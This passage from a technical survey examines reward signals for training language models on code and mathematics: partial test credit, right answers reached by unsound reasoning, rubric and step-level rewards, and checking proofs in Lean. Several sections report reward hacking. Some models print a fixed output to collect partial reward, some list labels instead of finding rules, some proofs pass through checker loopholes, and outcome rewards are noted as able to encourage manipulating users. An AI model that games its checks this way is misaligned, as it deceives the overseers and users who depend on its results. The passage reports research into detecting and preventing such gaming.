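The tests themselves are part of the problem, because developers don't write them to measure progress in equal steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that for 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. They argue that easy tests dominate the reward through sheer numbers. To see how, give test $j$ a weight $w_j$, let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes it and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho_j$ be the share of the group that passes. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage of program $i$ is

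$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,(t_{ij} - \rho_j)$$

Tests that every program passes contribute nothing, however many there are. The influential tests are the ones most programs pass but a few fail. If 90% of the group passes a test, passing it adds $0.1\,w_j$ to a program's score relative to the group average, and failing it subtracts $0.9\,w_j$. If a program fails 50 tests of the same easy feature, the penalty is 50 times as large, and passing one hard test does little to offset it.

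Wang and colleagues give harder tests more weight and divide each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty. They trained Qwen3-8B to write programs in up to four attempts, giving it the test results after each one, and measured its accuracy on problems from the Codeforces competition site.

| Reward | Codeforces accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 31.6 |
| Share of tests | 29.4 |
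| Tests weighted by difficulty only | 35.2 |
| Both corrections | 37.6 |
| Both corrections, plus all-or-nothing reward with a bonus for fewer attempts | 40.4 |

The corrected partial credit accounted for 5.8 of the 8.8 points gained in the last row, since the all-or-nothing reward with the bonus for fewer attempts reached 34.7 without it. The advantage was much smaller when the model had only one attempt, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. There the full method beat all-or-nothing reward by an average of 1.3 points over six benchmarks.

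Raw test counts are even less suitable for software repair. Most tests in an existing project already pass and are there to catch new damage, while only a few check the requested change. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the share of tests passed collapsed early, with the model learning to leave the code alone. When a patch changed anything, the average penalty for damage was 3.7 times the average reward for progress, and 58% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the share of passing tests unchanged.

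Xu and colleagues correct this by grouping the tests that fail on exactly the same patches in a batch and counting each group once. Suppose a project has nine passing tests and one that fails because of a bug. Patch A fixes the bug but breaks a feature covered by four tests, and patch B does nothing. A passes six of the ten tests and B passes nine, so B scores higher on the share of tests passed. After grouping, the four broken tests form one group and the bug's test forms another, each with a weight of one half. The five tests that both patches pass get no weight. A and B now score 0.5 each.

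With this scoring of final patches, the model solved 35.8% of issues on the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 34.6% for all-or-nothing reward. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 19.9%, compared with 16.5%. Scoring intermediate versions of the code as well raised the results to 38.3% and 20.2%. The weights of Wang and colleagues, adapted to this task, matched all-or-nothing reward on SWE-bench Verified and beat it by 3 points on SWE-bench Pro, so a correction that works for competition problems may not work as well on software issues.

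Rewarding a model for something easier than the task can also teach it to do only the easier thing. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to program in Lua and, in two runs, gave a reward of 0.2 to any program that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed answer such as "0". This gets more reward than a real attempt whenever the real attempt would average less than 0.2. For example, an attempt that succeeds 5% of the time, runs with the wrong output 40% of the time and otherwise crashes averages only 0.13. Accuracy on held-out problems was 13% and 16% in these runs, against 25% with all-or-nothing reward. On a second benchmark, accuracy fell from 23% to 19% and 20%, but repeat runs with all-or-nothing reward also varied between 20% and 23%, so the held-out problems give clearer evidence.

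Training with the raw share of tests passed as the reward can still go well. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) used this reward for code when training an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code. Accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark rose from 58.5% to 61.6% over reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on code, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the graded reward. The case for partial credit is stronger when a model never succeeds at the start, since all-or-nothing reward then gives it nothing to learn from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied artificial families of programming problems that a pretrained model failed in every one of many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, accuracy on some of them suddenly became nearly perfect. A warm-up phase with graded rewards was one of several techniques used, along with replaying earlier successes and ordering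 problems by difficulty.

These experiments mostly compare graded with all-or-nothing rewards, so they provide little evidence about what happens to partial credit when it is converted to pairs. The closest evidence is a baseline from Wang and colleagues, in which the graded scores came from a reward model trained on preference pairs between programs. With one attempt per problem, it averaged 0.9 points below all-or-nothing reward, and with several attempts training collapsed. A learned model makes mistakes that a test suite doesn't, so these results may not be due to the pairs omitting how much better one program is than the other. Researchers could isolate the effect of that omission by training on pairs from the same test counts, once with the plain DPO loss and once with the squared loss that includes the difference in counts.

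## Sound reasoning: right answers reached by invalid steps

Counting passed tests grades a program only by its results, and checking the final answer grades a mathematics solution only by its last line. Written reasoning is *sound* if every step follows validly from the problem and the steps before it, and the steps together justify the answer. A sound solution ends in the right answer, but so does a false positive such as S3, whose reasoning is unsound.

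The verifier ranks S3 above S2 on the pen problem, and training on its results can favour the worse derivation even when the group contains a sound solution. The valid opening, 12/3 = 4, appears in S1, S5 and S2, whose GRPO advantages sum to +0.41, while S3's invalid opening, 12 × 2 = 24, gets +0.82. Forming pairs neither causes nor fixes this imbalance, because DPO on all six pairs starts with the same two-to-one ratio. The three responses with the valid opening have four wins and three losses between them, a net of one, while S3 has two wins and no losses, a net of two.

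Pairs could carry information about soundness if the labels came from a source other than the verifier. The verifier scores S1 and S3 equally, but a judge who compared their reasoning would prefer S1, and the model would learn something about soundness from that pair. Such pairs still couldn't show that every right answer in a group was reached by unsound reasoning.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that collecting more of the verifier's results cannot replace such a judge. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, and "correct" can here mean "sound". The verifier returns the same rewards whether every accepted solution is sound or a third of them are not, so training runs the same way and leaves the same record in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both,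 and no correction based on it can guarantee to make false positives rarer without also making sound solutions rarer. A judge who reads the steps avoids this limit only by knowing something about valid inference that the verifier didn't supply.

### Six types of false positive

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on final-answer correctness and had it answer 170 problems from four competition-style benchmarks four times each. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then sorted the false positives into six types.

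| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares the rule true for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct value after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
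| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the problem asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

S3 belongs to the last type, which includes errors that cancel. The types differ in seriousness. A solution that divides by $x$ without comment may need only one more line, while a miracle step leaves no argument to repair. The rate of false positives therefore depends on how strict the annotators are. Human annotators labelled 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%) as false positives.

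Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps happen when the model already has access to the answer. To test this, they made the model answer without any written reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other types of false positive.

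This fits the idea that the model memorised answers during pretraining and jumps to them when a derivation fails, but the evidence is indirect. A model can have the right answer somewhere among 64 candidates without having memorised it, and some problems may have answers that are easier to estimate. The comparison is also only between kinds of false positive, so it doesn't show that recall is higher for miracle steps than for problems the model solves soundly. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation a correlation. Whether the written steps produce the answer is separate from whether they are valid, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training on final answers doesn't generally ensure either.

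### Training on a rubric

Their remedy is to reward the whole solution according to a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to allow any valid method and use criteria that a grader could observe, such as a stated reason for each link between steps. Gemini then scored sample solutions, and they trained a small Qwen3 model to predict these scores from the problem, rubric and solution. The score from this *rubric reward model* replaced the verifier's reward during reinforcement learning.

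Mang and colleagues compared the rubric model with two other ways to detect false positives, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances catching false positives against raising false alarms. The rubric model scored 0.69, a similar small model given only a description of the six types scored 0.55, and an existing process reward model scored 0.38. The rubric model's intermediate scores were also informative. Among right answers, 98% of those it scored 0 were false positives, compared with 18% of those it scored 10, the highest possible reward.

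The main experiment trained the same base model for 200 steps with each reward. Evaluation used *verified* Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the model trained on answers scored 26.7% and the one trained on rubrics scored 62.6%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is about 11 problems. The gap between ordinary and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points, so ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Much of the improvement therefore came from solving more problems, as well as from better justifying answers the model could already reach.

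Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the new model wrote longer solutions with more room for them. These counts leave out false positives with a perfect rubric score, which this reward can't discourage. The overall change was smaller in the human labels. The rubric-trained model gave 304 sound solutions, up from 251, but the number of false positives stayed at 153, so their share of right answers fell from 38% to 33% (153 of 457).

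Gemini also judged soundness in the main evaluation, which could have favoured a model trained on Gemini's standards. A comparison with the human labels shows little sign of this bias. Gemini caught 295 of 304 false positives, and it wrongly rejected about 17% of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16% of the other model's. So the verified scores are probably somewhat too low for both models.

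The reason the rubric reward worked is less clear. It drew on Gemini, a much stronger model, so the policy may have benefited from Gemini's mathematical ability regardless of the rubric format. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. A fair test would have Gemini score solutions directly, without rubrics, which they considered too expensive. Later evidence suggests that the strength of the grader matters a lot. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), small models with a full marking template inflated the scores of wrong proofs that resembled right ones, by nearly 5 points out of 7 in one case. A grader without the template found four structural errors in that proof. Larger models used the template without this problem. Mang and colleagues trained their small grader for the task, so it may not share the weakness, but a rubric alone doesn't guarantee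 sound grading.

They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems chosen because every right answer from their own model had been a false positive. GPT-5 reached 29 right answers, 4 of them unsound, and o4-mini reached 25, 12 of them unsound. Those rates are now out of date. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under a standard that gives no marks if an essential step lacks a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) likewise found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the largest and best models. The problem still matters for training, because a policy has to learn from whatever solutions it can produce at the time.

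### When rewarding answers favours sound reasoning

A verifier can encourage soundness without recording it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, start from the premise that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after unsound reasoning, and $p_s$ the share of responses with sound reasoning. The average reward in a large group is then $p_s\alpha + (1-p_s)\beta$. Subtracting it from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the average GRPO advantage of each kind of response:

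$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p_s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha > \beta$, the average is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely, although the reward depends only on the answer.

These averages hide the false positives. Suppose 20% of responses are sound and always right, and 30% of the others also reach the right answer. The average advantage is +1.13 for sound responses and −0.28 for unsound ones. But the unsound group includes both wrong answers, at −0.89, and false positives, which reach the right answer by invalid steps and get the same +1.13 as sound responses. Training reduces unsound reasoning overall by removing the responses with wrong answers.

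Sound reasoning can therefore become more common while false positives take up a growing share of the right answers. Moya and colleagues derive the condition for this. Let $\bar s_S$, $\bar s_F$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average score-gradients of sound right answers, false positives and wrong answers, and let $q$ be the share of right answers that are false positives. Under direct gradient training on the verifier's reward, $q$ grows when

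$$(\bar s_F - \bar s_S)\cdot(\bar s_S - \bar s_-) + q\,\lVert \bar s_F - \bar s_S\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ because common false positives contribute more to the update. The first term can have either sign, and is negative when moving from wrong answers towards sound ones also leads away from false positives. For a toy model with three responses, one of each kind, each with its own adjustable score, the condition reduces to $q > 0.5$. In the example above $q$ is 0.55, so both kinds of right answer would become more likely, but the false positives would grow faster. In a language model the outcome depends on what the responses share. A valid method can help on many other problems, which should favour it over a trick that works on one.

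Wen and colleagues tested their argument with a measure that ignores false positives. If $c$ of $G$ responses to a problem are right, and $d$ of them also have sound reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-c}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-d}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer. The difference matters most when $K$ is large. On AIME, random guessing has a 64% chance of producing at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts. Earlier researchers found that base models catch up with reinforcement-trained ones on Pass@K as $K$ grows, and concluded that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent.

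Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution three times, and the researchers inspected some of the hardest cases by hand. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. Some of the base model's correct answers had almost no support. In one solution, it assumed that a rhombus was a square. In another, it wrote formulas for the volume of a tetrahedron, never evaluated them, and gave the correct answer, 104.

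The other benchmarks gave weaker results. The trained model had little advantage on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions too, and none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In a training run of their own, Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flaws.

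### Recalled and guessed answers

The premise $\alpha > \beta$ seems to hold for finished solutions, since a complete and valid derivation almost always ends in the right answer. But a model attempting a derivation makes mistakes. If its derivations reach the right answer 70% of the time and recall does so 90% of the time, recall earns more reward. With equal numbers of each, the average advantage is −0.25 for attempting a derivation and +0.25 for recalling. The premise then fails for the approaches the model chooses between, and training moves it towards recall. Wen and colleagues accept that the premise can fail this way when a pretraining bias happens to produce right answers.

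Some Qwen models seem to have memorised benchmark answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen2.5-Math model whose MATH-500 score had risen after training with rewards unrelated to sound reasoning, some of them deliberately wrong. The model became more confident of the answers but worse at predicting the full text. This pattern didn't appear in Llama or OLMo models, or on a benchmark that Qwen hadn't seen. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower the performance that depended on memorised answers by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the middle layers. The experiment shows that scores on a familiar benchmark can rise without better reasoning, but it doesn't show that accurate rewards usually work through recall.

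Guessing has a milder effect. Suppose again that 20% of responses are sound and right, and that the rest guess. With four options, a quarter of the guesses succeed, so half of all right answers are false positives. With a thousand possible answers, that share falls to 0.4%. In both cases $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so the premise holds, but the signal is much weaker with four options. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, trained a model that reads images and text on geometry problems in both formats. Accuracy improved by 5.6 points with multiple-choice questions and by 12.0 with open answers. When they cut solutions short and let the model finish them again, the same beginning often led to different options.

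Mang's and Wen's findings are mostly compatible because the two studies addressed different questions. Wen and colleagues compared a model with its untrained base and found more sound reasoning after training. Mang and colleagues compared two trained models and found that rewarding answers leaves many false positives, which Wen's training run also shows. Memorised answers may explain some of the remaining difference. The clearest evidence that rewarding answers implicitly encourages sound reasoning came from AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. Mang's benchmarks were all older, and Yan and colleagues found signs of memorisation in a larger Qwen3 model.

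Studies disagree about whether the share of false positives falls during training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on final answers and found that the share stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. Their model and judge both differed from Wen's, so an obvious next step is to apply one judge to both training runs. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, suggest that the answer varies by problem. In three small models, 17% to 30% of the problems that were hard at the start stayed unsolved despite occasional right answers. In the model they examined most closely, the reasoning behind those right answers was poor and barely improved during training, while reasoning on other hard problems did improve. The updates from these solutions also pointed in unusual directions, so progress on other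 problems didn't carry over.

Ding and colleagues found that false positives (right answers reached by invalid steps) can be useful early on, when the model has few sound solutions to learn from. They therefore gave a reward of 1 for a sound right answer, 0 for a false positive and −1 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, a false positive has a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and its advantage becomes negative when sound answers outnumber wrong ones. The method reduced the share of false positives and raised accuracy on AIME and on a set of graduate-level science questions. It required a trained detector of false positives, so the extra information again came from outside the verifier.

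### Proofs that a program can check

In formal mathematics, the verifier can check soundness. Lean is a language in which people and models write theorems and proofs, and a small program, the *kernel*, checks that each inference is valid. A version of S3 in Lean would fail because it would have to prove that 12 pens cost £24 from the fact that three cost £2. If the kernel works correctly, every accepted proof is sound, so turning the results into pairs still favours sound proofs over unsound ones. But the pass-or-fail check gives no credit for partial progress, and any informal reasoning the model writes before the proof remains unchecked.

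Real checkers have had loopholes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let at least three invalid proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives an example of an invalid proof that compiled. It had the usual parts of a proof by induction, but the inductive step rested on a placeholder that Lean uses for unproved claims. Listing the axioms the proof depended on exposed the gap. A reward based only on successful compilation would have treated the proof as sound.

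Stricter checking closes these loopholes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark built on conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős, uses a checker that reruns the whole submission through the kernel. The checker accepts only a proof of the exact statement given, using no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Readers then have to trust the kernel, the checker and the isolated environment in which they run, but not the model that wrote the proof.

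Formal proof rules out invalid steps, but people still have to check that the theorem is the intended one. A valid proof of a badly translated theorem doesn't prove what the mathematician meant. For this reason, *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which translated part of a major result about quantum computing into Lean, added mathematical review to its automatic checks. One of the automatic checks looked for theorems that assume something close to their own conclusion. Lean would accept a proof of such a theorem because the conclusion does follow from the assumptions.

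No such checker exists for proofs in ordinary language, so a reward has to come from a person or model that reads the argument. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs marked by experts, warns that training on right-or-wrong labels alone could reinforce writing that only looks rigorous.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Code is further from the ideal. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass if its errors occur on others. Unlike a right answer reached by invalid steps, this false positive fails the intended task. It also passes every time it appears, so the error doesn't average out like random noise.

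In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such errors affect training. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 Python exercises, one with the original tests (about 3 per exercise) and the other with about 105 per exercise. Zhang then audited all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were wrong, and the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the version trained with stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher, and Zhang estimated that its advantage was probably at most 0.75 points.

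False positives were as common in the first few training steps as later, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have kept rewarding existing errors without teaching the model to seek out weak tests. Zhang repeated the design with two other models and again found many wrong programs among the rewarded ones. The models were all small and the runs lasted only 400 steps, so the results don't rule out worse effects in larger models or longer training.

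Other tasks already show worse effects. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a general rule from labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output gave the right label for each example, and training taught models to list the labels instead of finding a rule. When the verifier also required the output to work on logically equivalent versions of the task, the shortcut disappeared. One plausible reason for the difference from Zhang's result is that listing labels works, and so gets reinforced, on every problem of this kind, whereas a weak test usually rewards one particular wrong program.

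Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward from the verifier rose while its correctness fell. They reversed the decline by auditing some of the accepted responses and using the results to correct each update, which made false positives less likely and correct responses more likely. The audits had to supply labels that the verifier could not, but they did not have to cover every response.

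## What step labels record and what they miss

A judge can label each step of a solution instead of giving one verdict on the whole. Developers use the term "step label" for two different measurements. A *validity label* records whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A *value label* estimates how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step onwards. Value labels are easier to produce because a program can compute them from final answers alone, but this also means that an invalid step can get a high value label if solutions that continue from it often reach the right answer.

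### Valid steps and promising steps

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced value labels without human annotators. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a model called the *completer* finish it several times, and checked the final answers. The *soft* label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The *hard* label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

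The pen problem shows how these labels differ from validity. The success counts in the table are invented but plausible. In this example, the completer writes eight continuations from each point, and five of the eight that start from the problem alone succeed. After the last step the answer is fixed, so the count is 8 or 0.

| Step | Valid? | Successes out of 8 | Hard label | Change in success rate |
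|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2: 12/3 = 4 | Yes | 6 | 1 | +0.125 |
| S2: 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes | 7 | 1 | +0.125 |
| S2: 8 × 0.25 = 2 | Yes | 6 | 1 | −0.125 |
| S2: 8 − 2 = 5 | No | 0 | 0 | −0.75 |
| S3: 12 × 2 = 24 | No | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| S3: 24 × 0.25 = 6 | No | 8 | 1 | +0.875 |

Both kinds of label mark the last line of S2 as wrong. They differ on its third step, which is valid but slightly lowers the success rate because it leaves a subtraction to do. They differ much more on S3, where neither step is valid but both have a hard label of 1. The second step raises the success rate more than any other step in the table, because it cancels the first error and a step gets credit for that when labels are based on final answers.

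The changes also add up in a way that limits what value labels can contribute. Let $V_t$ be the success rate after step $t$, $V_0$ the rate from the bare problem, and $r$ the verifier's reward for the finished solution of $T$ steps. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}) = r - V_0$$

The total is −0.625 for S2 and +0.375 for S3, regardless of the intermediate values. If the completer is the policy itself, $V_0$ is the pass rate, and these totals are the GRPO advantages without division by the standard deviation. Value labels spread the verifier's reward over the steps, which can speed up learning, but S3 still has a higher total than S2.

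In practice the two kinds of label often agree, because most invalid steps make a right answer less likely. The *Math-Shepherd* team labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, and the hard labels matched 86% of the human labels with four continuations per step. More continuations made the match worse, which the team attributed to false positives. For example, the first step of S3 has a success rate of one in eight, so its chance of getting a hard label of 1 is 41% with four continuations, 66% with eight, and more than 99.9% with 64. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew, but reward models trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

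Value labels also depend on the completer. They became noticeably less accurate when the completer had not trained on the questions it was completing. But a completer that has memorised the answer could succeed after any step, even a wrong one, and every step would then be labelled correct.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs less sampling. To find the first error in a failed solution, the method cuts the solution in the middle and samples continuations from that point. If any continuation succeeds, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. With eight continuations per cut, a 16-step solution needs about 32 continuations instead of 128. The method produced more than 1.5 million labels.

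The search assumes that a solution with an error can no longer reach the right answer. Suppose a model writes 12 × 2 = 24 and then 24 × 0.75 = 18. One of eight continuations from the first step reaches the right answer, so the search labels that step correct and the second wrong. But the mistake is in the first step, which gives the wrong price, and the second correctly applies the discount to it.

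### Pairs of next steps

Developers can turn either kind of label into preference pairs. In Step-DPO, a method that Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, both members of a pair continue the same partial solution. As *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, the partial solution $s_{<k}$ contains only correct steps, the winner $s_k^w$ is a correct next step, and the loser $s_k^l$ is an incorrect one. The loss is the DPO loss with the partial solution treated as part of the prompt:

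$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)$$

For S2, the partial solution is its three valid steps, the winner is 8 − 2 = 6 and the loser is 8 − 2 = 5. An ordinary pair of S1 and S2 would also lower the probability of the valid step 8 × 0.25 = 2, because that step appears only in the loser. The step pair avoids this by putting the step in the prompt. In S3 the first step is the error, so 12/3 = 4 is preferred to 12 × 2 = 24 and the second step gets no label.

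With value labels, the same procedure can favor the wrong continuation. The hard label for 12 × 2 = 24 is 1, so the method may treat that step as a correct opening and compare two ways of continuing. It would then prefer 24 × 0.25 = 6, which reaches the right answer, to 24 × 0.75 = 18, which follows from the previous line. Someone judging validity given that opening would prefer the second continuation.

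Readers can't always tell which kind of label a data set's pairs contain. Liu and colleagues' survey describes some methods that use a stronger model to check each step's correctness and others that pick steps with high and low estimated values from a search. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses Step-DPO as a baseline and describes its labels as per-step correctness, but they come from a reward model that tests whether sampled completions reach the right answer.

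Step pairs lose the same information as pairs of whole responses, but at a smaller scale. If every sampled next step is wrong, no pair forms and the data don't record the failure. If every step is valid, validity labels can't rank them, although value labels may still rank 8 × 0.75 = 6 above 8 × 0.25 = 2. The pair then records which step ranked higher but not by how much. *CPL* (2024) adds estimates of the two steps' values back into the loss, on the grounds that the gaps vary widely from pair to pair.

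A theorem in *GPO* (2025) appears to make this unnecessary, but it depends on how the winner of each pair is chosen. Let $A$ be how much a step improves on the average next step. According to the theorem, step-level DPO with preferences set by $A$ has the same optimal policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$. The size of $A$ must therefore be recoverable from the pairs, and it is if the better step wins with the Bradley–Terry probability. If the better step wins every time, as it does when a program compares two estimates, the pairs contain only the order and the equivalence fails.

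### The first comparisons with outcome labels

Uesato and colleagues measured how step labels affect both answers and reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, either an *outcome reward model* trained on final answers or a *step reward model* trained on human step labels. Annotators then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each trained system.

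| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Step reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
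| Own solutions picked by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human-written solutions, then own solutions picked by outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human-written solutions, then own solutions built with step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The first two rows have similar answer errors, but the model trained only on final answers made more reasoning errors. However, this comparison tests imitation of complete human solutions, a richer form of process supervision than step labels. In the last two rows, where only the reward model differs, human step labels made no visible difference to answers or reasoning.

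A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its scores after each step agreed with human validity labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that an optimally trained outcome model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of a right final answer, which is a value label. On grade-school arithmetic, a valid partial solution usually has a high value. Uesato and colleagues warned that the match may not carry over to tasks where bad steps help produce a well-rated outcome. Their example was manipulating users, which could raise reported satisfaction.

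The reasoning figures are also imprecise. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one was enough. The 5.5% in the sixth row would range from 2.6% to 8.4%. The difference between the 12.4% and the 5.5% is the main evidence that an outcome reward model can substitute for step labels in training, but it is smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

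Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. They used their step reward model to choose among a GPT-4 model's solutions, and it picked a right answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on very different data, so the team ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models.

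In that comparison, the large step reward model took the place of human annotators. It labelled each step in a set of solutions and also gave each whole solution a single label. A third set of labels came from checking the final answers. Small reward models trained on the step labels were best at choosing solutions, followed by those trained on the whole-solution labels and then those trained on the final-answer labels.

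Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the large model's single verdicts and the answer check to false positives, solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong method. The large model marked these as wrong, while the answer check marked them as right. Finer feedback can't explain the gap, since both sets of labels have one bit per solution. Only the gap between step labels and the large model's single verdicts measures the benefit of locating the first mistake. They considered this comparison more relevant because they thought mathematics problems overstate how often a wrong method reaches a right result. The test counted only right final answers, and they didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so neither experiment shows whether step labels make a policy reason more soundly.

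The human labels in that study also mixed validity with progress. Under the instructions, a step was "positive" only if it was correct and moved towards the solution, and "neutral" if it was correct but made no progress. In an early phase, annotators extended solutions one acceptable step at a time, and some got stuck writing long runs of reasonable statements that made no progress. Annotators judging validity alone would approve every step in such a solution.

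### Crediting each step separately

Newer experiments use step labels to train the policy itself. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first measured how often a single reward for a whole response misjudges its steps. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had another model judge each step.

| Solutions | Number | Steps | Steps judged wrong |
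|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every step right | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
| Right answer, some step wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong answer, every step right | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, some step wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of steps were wrong, and half of these solutions had at least one wrong step. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of steps were right. A reward based on the final answer therefore reinforces the wrong steps in the first group and penalizes about as many right steps as wrong ones in the second.

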